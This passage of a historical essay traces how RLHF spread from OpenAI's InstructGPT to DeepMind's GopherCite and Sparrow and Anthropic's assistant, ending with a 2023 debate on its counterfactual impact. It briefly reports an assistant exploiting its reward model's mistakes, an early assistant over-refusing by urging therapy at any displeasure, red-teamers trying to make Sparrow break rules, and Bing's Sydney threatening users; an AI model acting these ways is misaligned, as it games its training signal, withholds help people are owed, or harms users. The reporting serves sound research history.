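Ouyang and colleagues anticipated part of this. They repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, such as a numbered list of baby names for the model to continue. The results did not change significantly, although the larger models with the pretraining mix did slightly worse. New labelers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. The team also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labelers and tested them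 on data from the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72% for the first group to 70% for the second.

These checks largely answer the objection for GPT-3, but less so for FLAN and T0, which Ouyang and colleagues compared with InstructGPT on prompts from InstructGPT's users. A test on public datasets might have favored FLAN and T0, and InstructGPT did worse than even GPT-3 on some of those datasets. The 78% and 79% figures show that OpenAI's approach suited its customers' requests, which would matter most to a company deciding what to sell. They don't establish that RLHF is generally better than instruction tuning.

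### The alignment tax and the pretraining mix

Scores on public datasets fell sharply when OpenAI used PPO alone. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175 billion parameter models when the prompt included solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with the pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that require reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
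| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing the most sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

During PPO, OpenAI also trained the model on eight pieces of ordinary text for each answer it wrote. This restored most of the performance lost during PPO, with little effect on labelers' preferences. It worked less well when the prompt contained no solved examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO alone scored 13.1, and PPO with the added text scored only 15.2.

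Ouyang and colleagues also tested an alternative that a reader of the 2020 paper might have tried, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3 billion parameter model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not bring the scores back, and the reward fell sharply. They published this result and a value of γ that worked across model sizes, so other teams did not have to search for one.

The mix also had drawbacks. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it gave truthful and informative answers slightly less often than GPT-3 of the same size, while the other PPO models did better than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues warn that ordinary internet text may also reinforce undesirable behavior, and suggest filtering it.

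### What it cost

Ouyang and colleagues give the amount of computing used in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of calculations a machine performs in a day at a thousand trillion per second.

| Training of the 175 billion parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with the pretraining mix | 60 | 1.65% |
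| Both tuning steps | 64.9 | 1.8% |

A laboratory that could train a model like GPT-3 could tune it with less than a fiftieth of the computing used to train it. This figure leaves out the reward model, tests to find good settings, and failed runs. Ouyang and colleagues say only that data collection and training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. They do not disclose what they paid the labelers.

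PPO used about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, so a laboratory trying to save money could have skipped it. But both steps used little compute compared with training a larger base model, which was the usual way to get better results at the time. Ouyang and colleagues argue that, for their customers' tasks, tuning was a better use of money than making models bigger. The result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model supports this, and a smaller model is also much cheaper to run.

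### Why the results may have mattered more than the method

In December 2021, a research manager at Google or DeepMind could already look up the formulas. Deciding whether to assign a team to work on them was harder, and WebGPT's modest results with PPO were a reason to hesitate.

The InstructGPT paper made this decision much easier. It reported a 73% gain over supervised fine-tuning, with under 2% extra computing and about 40 labelers. Knowing that a project has worked elsewhere also helps once it has started. If the first PPO runs fail, the team can assume it has a mistake to find, rather than having to ask whether the idea works at all. Both effects are largest for teams that already have the engineers and the computing power.

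Some of this evidence would have been public without the paper. Customers could compare the models themselves and see OpenAI change the default. Jan Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic went to InstructGPT before the change. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "from a simple market perspective" the more aligned models were doing much better. Both were describing their own company's product, though the change of default supported their statements.

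Customers' choices showed that people wanted a model that follows instructions, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed, especially as the first beta model had used none. A competitor who saw only the product might have concluded that training on good example answers was enough. The InstructGPT paper's most distinctive evidence is its comparison of the SFT and PPO models.

The claim that this evidence influenced rivals is still inferred from what they needed to know. It resembles Rethink Priorities' finding about GPT-3, but the strongest support would be an insider's account of why a rival laboratory started work on RLHF. Laboratories that had already started would have learned less from the result.

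### How new it seemed

The people quoted at the launch did not present the method as a breakthrough. Sutskever told VentureBeat that OpenAI had used "very simple techniques". Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the open research group EleutherAI who had no part in the work, found the performance impressive and said it showed how far RLHF had come. He was most interested in the application, calling InstructGPT "one of the first applications of RLHF to an actual consumer-facing thing". He also thought RLHF would probably become a standard method for many tasks. His reaction fits the table of sources, since he treated RLHF itself as familiar.

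Other coverage included less of the technique's history. Kahn presented the models as progress in getting AI systems to do what people want, and *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model* described a more reliable successor to GPT-3. Kahn also reported that InstructGPT had only about 1.5 billion parameters, although OpenAI had trained versions with up to 175 billion, a mistake that suggests how strongly the small model's success stood out.

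### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI did not release the InstructGPT models' parameters, the training code, the example answers, the rankings or the customers' prompts. It published samples of the models' output on public datasets, invented prompts that resemble the real ones, and a link to the labelers' full instructions for the final evaluation. This was less than OpenAI had released with the 2020 summarization paper.

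In a checklist attached to the later conference version, Ouyang and colleagues say they specified all the training details but did not include the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. They also added Anthropic's April 2022 paper on RLHF to that version's list of concurrent work.

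## March to October 2022: assistants trained at Anthropic, DeepMind and Google

Within six weeks of the InstructGPT preprint, two of OpenAI's rivals published systems trained with RLHF. On 16 March 2022, DeepMind announced GopherCite, which answers factual questions and quotes its sources. Anthropic published a general assistant on 12 April. DeepMind followed with a chatbot called Sparrow in September. Over the same months, a large academic collaboration and Google trained models to follow instructions without RLHF.

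If a laboratory's project was well under way by 27 January 2022, when OpenAI put the InstructGPT paper on its website, the paper was not the reason for starting it. Publication dates alone don't show whether a laboratory relied on the paper, so one also has to estimate how long the work took, check what the researchers cite, and see whether they used the details that were new in InstructGPT. Even then, this evidence can show only that the laboratory did not need this particular paper. Its staff may have learned the method from OpenAI's earlier papers or while working at OpenAI.

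### GopherCite's answers and quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind tuned Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter base model, to back up each answer with a quotation. DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gives an example. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, Gopher listed three years, one of them made up. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage giving the years as 1932 and 1980.

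GopherCite's software sends the user's question to Google Search and shows the model text from the pages it finds. The model writes an answer, the title of a page and a passage from that page. While the model writes the passage, the software allows only words that continue an exact quotation. As with WebGPT, the quotation helps labelers judge an answer without doing their own research.

DeepMind used Gopher, rather than people, to write example answers. The researchers put a few solved cases in Gopher's prompt, generated tens of thousands of answers, and paid contractors to pick out the good ones, which gave them about 5,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Contractors also compared pairs of answers, and the team kept only contractors who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test questions. The team trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 of these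 pairs.

For reinforcement learning, Menick and colleagues used A2C (advantage actor-critic) instead of PPO. In A2C, one part of the system predicts the reward for an answer. If the actual reward is higher than predicted, the algorithm makes the answer more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. PPO works in much the same way but limits how far a single batch of answers can change the model. DeepMind also applied the KL penalty differently. OpenAI subtracts it from the reward, while DeepMind added it to the quantity that training minimizes:

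loss = α × KL divergence + (1 − α) × A2C loss

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α keeps the model closer to the SFT model it started as.

Labelers then judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation supported it. The table gives the share of answers that passed both tests.

| Questions | Training | First answer | Best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed into Google | SFT | 50% | 80% |
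| Typed into Google | SFT, then A2C | 61% | 75% |
| From "Explain Like I'm Five" | SFT | 36% | 58% |
| From "Explain Like I'm Five" | SFT, then A2C | 46% | 67% (best of 16) |

The tests were small, with 115 questions in the first set and 121 in the second, and the margins of error are 6 to 8 percentage points. Still, reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about 10 points on both sets. Choosing the best of many answers helped more, and once the team did that, reinforcement learning no longer had a consistent advantage. Nakano and colleagues had found a similar result with WebGPT. DeepMind's results supported learning from comparisons but left it unclear how much reinforcement learning added.

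DeepMind also used the reward model to determine when GopherCite should reply "I don't know". When it declined about 30% of the questions, more than 90% of its remaining answers to the Google questions passed. But a supported answer can still be false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

### Why 48 days was too short

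DeepMind announced GopherCite 48 days after OpenAI posted the InstructGPT paper and 12 days after the preprint. That was too little time to borrow anything important. Menick and colleagues completed six full cycles of collecting ratings, training an SFT model and a reward model, and running reinforcement learning, four for short factual answers and two for longer explanations. Fitting these into 48 days would have meant finishing one every eight days, with no time left for the final tests or for writing the paper.

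There is more direct evidence that the project began earlier. Menick and colleagues write that WebGPT came out while they were developing GopherCite, so they had started by mid-December 2021. They took their reinforcement learning set-up from a February 2022 DeepMind paper that trained one language model to provoke bad answers from another. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both projects, told Daniel Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that the February project had reused software built for other work, including GopherCite, with hardly any changes. DeepMind therefore had working software for training language models on human preferences before it finished the February paper.

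The GopherCite paper's reference list fits this timing. It includes web pages that the team consulted on 19 February but not the InstructGPT paper. Menick and colleagues credit OpenAI's papers from 2017, 2019 and 2020 for their approach. The missing citation does not prove that nobody at DeepMind had read about InstructGPT, but GopherCite's training also used neither of InstructGPT's new elements, the pretraining mix and the example answers written by labelers.

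### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Anthropic's paper came closer to InstructGPT because it described an assistant trained for any task in text. Anthropic had described such an assistant in December 2021 but reported no reinforcement learning. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues reported using PPO to train models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Anthropic's researchers collected two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to make the assistant misbehave, such as by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. They then trained the reward model to give that reply the lower score.

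Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Some early versions of the assistant advised users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that refusing was easier to learn than helping. Because crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, the data also contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as explaining what is wrong with it. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and advised others to have crowdworkers pick the best reply instead.

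InstructGPT had no separate training for harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues list several other differences between their method and OpenAI's. They skipped supervised fine-tuning on written examples and started from the context-distilled model described in their December 2021 paper. Their reward models had up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI's had 6 billion. They did not mix pretraining data into reinforcement learning. They also kept updating the assistant that crowdworkers talked to, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons used outputs from supervised fine-tuned models.

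Anthropic also managed its labelers less strictly than OpenAI did. It picked crowdworkers for how well they wrote, not how often they agreed with its researchers, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The crowdworkers and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarization work. The assistant still improved a great deal, so OpenAI's careful labeler management was apparently not essential.

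### Weekly retraining

A reward model is least reliable on answers better than any it has seen, and reinforcement learning produces such answers. Bai and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained an assistant against the first model and scored its answers with both. The two sets of scores rose together until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the assistant was exploiting the first model's mistakes.

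To fix this, about once a week they had crowdworkers compare the latest assistant's responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant from scratch. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had already tried collecting comparisons during training, but with far smaller models and narrower tasks.

To check that the improvement did not come just from more data, Anthropic trained two assistants on the same number of comparisons. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies. The other learned from equal parts of this kind of comparison, comparisons of replies chosen by best-of-n sampling, and comparisons from the weekly retraining. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

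They also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the writers had also made up the requests, many of which were easy. In a harder conversation, the assistant maintained that five is greater than seven.

### Reward and the square root of drift

Anthropic also found that, for much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the initial model. OpenAI had not reported this relationship.

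Bai and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose training changes the model by a small amount ε. Nobody had optimized the starting model for this reward, so it is not at a peak, and a small step in the right direction raises the reward roughly in proportion to ε. The KL divergence starts at zero, its lowest possible value. Near a minimum a curve is flat, so the divergence grows in proportion to ε². With a and b as constants,

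gain in reward ≈ a × ε

KL divergence ≈ b × ε²

Solving the second equation for ε and putting the result into the first gives

gain in reward ≈ (a / √b) × √(KL divergence)

If a model gained 1 point of reward by drifting 4 nats, for example, it would gain 2 points at 16 nats and 3 points at 36. The lines for models of different sizes were also roughly parallel, and Bai and colleagues conjecture that a laboratory could therefore predict the results of an expensive run from a cheap one.

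They also found that they hardly needed the KL penalty. They set its strength to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points. In 2019, by contrast, a model trained without a penalty soon produced strings of repeated words.

### Gains where OpenAI found losses

At OpenAI, PPO alone had lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. Anthropic's small models also got worse after RLHF. But its two largest models, with about 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved on six of seven tests when the prompt contained no solved examples, and scored about the same as before when it contained some. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models that Anthropic had already trained on code.

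Model size cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic got different results, since the largest InstructGPT model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI's biggest losses were in translation and in answering questions about a passage, and Anthropic's seven tests included neither. Anthropic trained a good assistant without the pretraining mix, which was the closest thing to a new method in the InstructGPT paper.

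### When Anthropic's work began

Anthropic published its results 75 days after OpenAI posted the InstructGPT paper and 39 days after the preprint appeared. Bai and colleagues do not say when they began collecting data, but the amount they collected allows a rough estimate of the start date.

| Stage | Source of the replies | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First | The context-distilled model | 86,000 |
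| Second | Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 54,000 |
| Third | Assistants trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 |

The third stage lasted about five weeks. At the same pace, the first two would have taken 32 weeks. They may well have gone faster, but even at four times the pace they would have taken eight weeks, for a total of 91 days. That is longer than 75 days, without counting the time needed to analyze the results and write the paper. Anthropic had also built an interface for collecting comparisons by December, when it published its first assistant paper. So it very probably began collecting this data before 27 January, although it may not have run PPO at full scale by then.

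Bai and colleagues had read the InstructGPT paper by the time they published, since they discuss it at length and tested their own assistant on its example prompts. The paper could have influenced how they presented and evaluated their work, but their method differs from OpenAI's on most points where they had a choice.

Even if OpenAI had never published the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic's paper of 12 April would have given readers evidence that RLHF can produce a general assistant. Anthropic also released its helpfulness comparisons, whereas OpenAI had withheld its comparison data. Bai and colleagues complained that sharing such data was not standard practice and argued that companies should keep it separate from commercial data, so that they could not cite customers' privacy as a reason to withhold it. Unlike OpenAI's paper, the April paper did not compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning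 on human-written answers, report how much compute each stage used, or show that customers would choose the result.

### The assistant Anthropic did not release

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of its assistant Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished the training that summer, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Both dates could be right if Anthropic trained a first version in the spring and kept improving it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he gave a similar account on a podcast years later.

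These accounts come from Anthropic and its chief executive, and they flatter the company. However, the April paper shows that Anthropic had a working assistant by then, and Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says that some outside researchers had access to Claude in 2022. None of the accounts explains how Anthropic trained the first Claude, so they are better evidence of what the company could build than of how it did so. They also mean that the lack of a rival product in 2022 is poor evidence that rivals did not know how to make one.

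### Sparrow's rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) introduced Sparrow, DeepMind's second system, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. The paper appeared about eight months after OpenAI posted the InstructGPT paper, which it cites, so DeepMind had plenty of time to borrow from OpenAI. Sparrow answers questions in conversation and can search the web for evidence. It began as Chinchilla, a 70 billion parameter base model, with a prompt that showed how a good assistant behaves.

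Anthropic had let crowdworkers decide what counts as harmful. DeepMind instead wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, people picked the best of several replies. In another, each person received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, then reported whether it had. DeepMind used data from the first task to train reward models that predicted which reply people would prefer, and data from the second to train reward models that predicted whether Sparrow had broken a given rule. It then trained Sparrow with A2C, using both kinds of reward model at once.

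Breaking good behavior into rules makes failures easier to find and fix. A labeler asked whether a reply is "harmful" may overlook a claim to have a body, but will notice it if asked only whether Sparrow claimed to have one. When Sparrow answered a factual question with evidence, people found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. People also preferred its replies to those of versions that relied on prompting or supervised fine-tuning alone. However, Glaese and colleagues found that their training could amplify some biases in how Sparrow treated different groups.

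Sparrow is weaker evidence of independent work than GopherCite because it came late and cites InstructGPT. But most of its parts have an obvious earlier source. A2C and the quoted evidence came from GopherCite, which several of the same people had worked on, and the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness came from Anthropic. Glaese and colleagues cite InstructGPT for the general practice of repeatedly collecting judgments and retraining, but the same sentence also cites OpenAI's 2020 paper, which had already described that practice.

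| | GopherCite | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since OpenAI posted InstructGPT | 48 days | 75 days | About eight months |
| Cites InstructGPT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest model | 280 billion parameters | 52 billion | 70 billion |
| Requests | Factual questions | Any task in text | Questions in conversation |
| Starting point | SFT on the model's own best answers | Context distillation | A prompt |
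| Reinforcement learning | A2C | PPO | A2C |

### More instructions instead of RLHF

Other groups continued to improve instruction tuning. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the Natural Instructions dataset from 61 tasks to 1,616, in 55 languages. Eighty-eight volunteers and students contributed the tasks, and other contributors reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds. The work was first released in April 2022 and, given its scale, must also have begun before the InstructGPT paper appeared.

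Wang and colleagues used the dataset to tune an 11 billion parameter version of Google's T5, producing Tk-Instruct. On 119 English tasks not seen in training, it beat the 175 billion parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE scored out of 100. These figures come from a later revision of the paper. A multilingual version beat InstructGPT by 13.3 points on 35 tasks in other languages.

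This comparison favored Tk-Instruct just as OpenAI's tests had favored InstructGPT. The test tasks were new to Tk-Instruct, but they came from the same collection as its training tasks and had the same layout, a definition followed by examples. ROUGE-L also gives higher scores to short answers in the dataset's style, while InstructGPT had been trained to satisfy people making their own requests. Each model did best on the kind of instruction its makers had collected, so neither result shows that one method is better in general.

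Wang and colleagues also call the contribution of InstructGPT's various design choices "opaque" and blame the limited data that companies release. Ouyang and colleagues had published a good deal about those choices, including a comparison of SFT with PPO. But without the example answers and rankings, an outside group could not test whether better supervised data alone would have done as well.

In October 2022 Google introduced Flan-PaLM, the successor to FLAN, which it made by tuning a much larger model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, on instructions. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the training data covered 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets, whereas Wei and colleagues had used 62 datasets for FLAN. Some of the examples included step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Flan-PaLM beat the original PaLM by 9.4% on average.

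Nine months after OpenAI posted the InstructGPT paper, Google's most prominent published work on following instructions still used only supervised training. Google may have been working on RLHF privately. Instruction tuning was also cheaper than RLHF and already worked well on the tests Google cared about. But Google's publications did not yet show any change of course in response to the InstructGPT paper.

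### The same people at different laboratories

Three of the eight people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF for language models were working for its rivals by 2022. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had gone to Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving to DeepMind. All three worked directly on the new systems. Amodei led the building and testing of Anthropic's reinforcement learning software, Brown led its engineering, and Irving helped supervise GopherCite and was the last-named author on the Sparrow paper. Irving told Filan that at DeepMind he had continued the language work he began at OpenAI.

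Perrigo reports that Amodei and six other senior staff left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, and that seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. People who have done this kind of work know which problems to expect, including some that never appear in a paper. Still, Bai and colleagues write that they did not have much experience using reinforcement learning on large generative models, and that some of their training runs became unstable.

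Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT while at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic, where she helped design the evaluations for its assistant and the interface used to collect comparisons. Bai and colleagues thank Jan Leike, Jeff Wu and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI for comments on their draft, along with Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF.

These connections limit what the dates can prove about Anthropic. It very probably began work on its assistant before the InstructGPT paper was public, but some of its staff could have known the main results before then. Either way, Anthropic did not need the paper to learn how to train an assistant with RLHF. DeepMind had less obvious access to unpublished work at OpenAI, so GopherCite is the clearest evidence that a rival could apply RLHF to a very large model without the paper.

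GopherCite, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow all built on OpenAI's earlier papers, and former OpenAI researchers helped lead the work at both DeepMind and Anthropic. The three projects are therefore weak evidence of whether, or how soon, the method would have appeared if OpenAI had done no research on human feedback.

DeepMind has the better claim to having developed its approach independently. Three of its researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper with OpenAI, and Menick and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human preferences back to work by other groups in 2011. DeepMind also had large language models and long experience of reinforcement learning. It might have combined them without OpenAI's example, but a former leader of OpenAI's team helped supervise its 2022 language work on human preferences.

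## 2023: the dispute over whether RLHF would have spread anyway

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, revived an argument among people who think AI is advancing too fast. Many of the researchers behind RLHF regarded it as safety work, but critics asked whether it had mainly helped to speed AI up. In January 2023, Paul Christiano defended OpenAI's early research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments, and much of their exchange was about whether others would have adopted RLHF anyway. Christiano had left OpenAI nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, so even he was partly guessing about how the company built it.

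### Christiano's argument

Christiano was answering the objection that RLHF makes AI systems more profitable and so hastens the development of dangerous ones. He replied that RLHF was not yet very important to anyone's revenue, because imitation learning, his term for supervised fine-tuning, worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also thought it would become increasingly "overdetermined" that somebody would do it, meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. He wrote that his team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that others would have done so once it was.

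In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano guessed how much his work from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate it, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called both figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

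### Habryka's reply

Habryka thought ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He also argued that nobody else had been about to do it, because no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable, except Anthropic, had set up its own RLHF system between the two releases, by his count a year and a half (it was actually two and a half years). He did not consider Anthropic independent because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

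He also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency, saying they had argued in earlier debates that their work made a difference because others would probably not have done it. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen sooner or later, and that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem. His expectation is compatible with the work having made a difference if the benefit came from doing it early. But doing it early also gave companies a useful tool sooner, so Christiano still needed to show that this did little harm.

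### Schulman's team and the supervised substitute

Christiano pointed mainly to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as evidence that others would have done RLHF. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have tried RLHF or something equally good without any prompting. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

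Later interviews support Christiano on the facts. Manke, writing for the University of California, reports that Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Schulman told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that he redirected his team's work after GPT-3. But Schulman worked at OpenAI, where colleagues had been training models on human judgments since 2017. His example suggests OpenAI would have developed RLHF without Christiano. It does not show what would have happened if nobody at OpenAI had worked on human feedback, and it provides no evidence about Google.

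Habryka thought the likely crux was instead whether supervised training on good dialogues could have produced something like ChatGPT. Christiano thought it would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT stood out because OpenAI had trained it to converse with ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Habryka replied that good supervised data would have been much harder to produce. He also thought RLHF gave finer control over behavior, including over the controversial remarks that had caused earlier chatbots to fail. Christiano answered that written examples give more precise control, but that supervised training works less well. He attributed the earlier failures to much weaker underlying models.

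Other participants were just as divided. One attributed most of the excitement to ChatGPT's free and convenient interface. Another had found the older text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

### Billions of dollars and weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and several other models had also affected investment, and he thought that if each were credited with an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the total change.

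Habryka then explained that he guessed total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. He also guessed that it varied by about 50% depending on market conditions and products, and that products accounted for half of that variation. This puts the variation due to products at $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. Once Christiano realized that Habryka had defined investment very broadly, Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. Another participant thought the total was much too high, because a large technology company that spent $50 billion in a year at ordinary salaries and equipment costs would need about 55,000 people for AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000.

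A later comment also corrected the objection about adding up causes. Independent causes combine through their squares. If 100 of them each push investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical combined swing is

√(100 × 10²) = 100 billion dollars

and not 1,000 billion. Many causes can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without explaining more than the total.

Both men then estimated how much ChatGPT would shorten the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

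| Guess | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | 2% to 5% of a broadly defined total | About $10 billion |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of Christiano's work | A few days | No figure |

Habryka's number of weeks was higher mainly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending. He guessed that this made the money three to five times as effective. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

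These figures, none of them based on measurement, concern the date of AGI and the release of one product, not how long rivals would have taken to adopt RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his numbers its share would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. OpenAI's work could have led a rival laboratory to adopt RLHF a year sooner while moving the date of AGI by only a few weeks.

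### What separated GPT-3 from ChatGPT

OpenAI's documentation contradicts Habryka's claim that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The company's published model index for researchers shows several steps between the two, including a newer base model, GPT-3.5. Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022 and was good at language and code, and that his team built ChatGPT on it.

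GPT-3.5 was also the basis of two instruction-following models in the API. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 only by supervised fine-tuning, on human-written answers and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model and released it two days before ChatGPT. Comparing the two models therefore gives some idea of what reinforcement learning added.

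*How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from the data company Scale, made that comparison. The two models sorted 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops into positive, negative and neutral. When the prompt contained four solved examples, the supervised model got 91.6% right and the PPO model 87.2%, a difference of only 11 reviews. Without examples, the PPO model scored more than 30% higher than the supervised model and about matched that model's score with examples. When both models explained their choices, Scale's reviewers preferred the PPO model's explanation about 75% of the time, even though only the supervised model was given an example to follow.

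The PPO model could also write rhyming verse, which the supervised model mostly could not, but it was wordier. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the supervised model.

These results fit neither man's position perfectly. On the sorting task, PPO gave little or no benefit to people who knew how to write a good prompt, as Christiano's view would predict, but it helped a great deal when people typed a plain request, as most ChatGPT users did. Scale also had an interest in the outcome, since it had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003. OpenAI warned that it trained each model on the best data then available, so better data may account for some of the improvement.

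The InstructGPT paper reported a 73% preference for PPO over supervised fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well", although the supervised model in that test had less feedback to learn from. The training of text-davinci-002 partly corrected that disadvantage by using labelers' ratings to choose which outputs the model would imitate, so the model did not learn purely by imitating people. Google had already used a similar method for LaMDA.

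The index lists text-davinci-001, the model behind OpenAI's new default in January 2022, as supervised too. Supervised training is probably the "slightly different training method" that OpenAI had mentioned in its footnote. For ten months, then, customers who thought they were using models trained with the InstructGPT paper's method were using models trained without PPO. Their enthusiasm for these models gave rivals no reason to think that reinforcement learning was necessary.

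### Whether other laboratories had built it

Habryka's claim that only Anthropic had its own RLHF system was wrong, since DeepMind had already used RLHF to train GopherCite and Sparrow.

He could have defended a narrower claim. Neither system was a public product, and Google's published instruction-following work was still supervised. In the same thread, he asked for evidence of RLHF teams that did not descend from Christiano's organization or share its outlook. DeepMind is a poor example of such a team because its researchers had ties to OpenAI's early work. DeepMind's work shows that a rival could build RLHF without hiring most of OpenAI's team, but not that it would have thought RLHF worth building if OpenAI had never tried.

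### The argument from Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within days users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, had already unsettled users months earlier. Microsoft had been testing it in India, where reports of hostile replies date from November 2022, so the rush to follow ChatGPT cannot explain all of its problems.

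Later in the thread, Habryka cited Microsoft's Sydney as an apparent natural experiment. He argued that Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF and that the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that the company would have to use RLHF to fix it. His premise came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hastily fine-tuned on sample dialogues.

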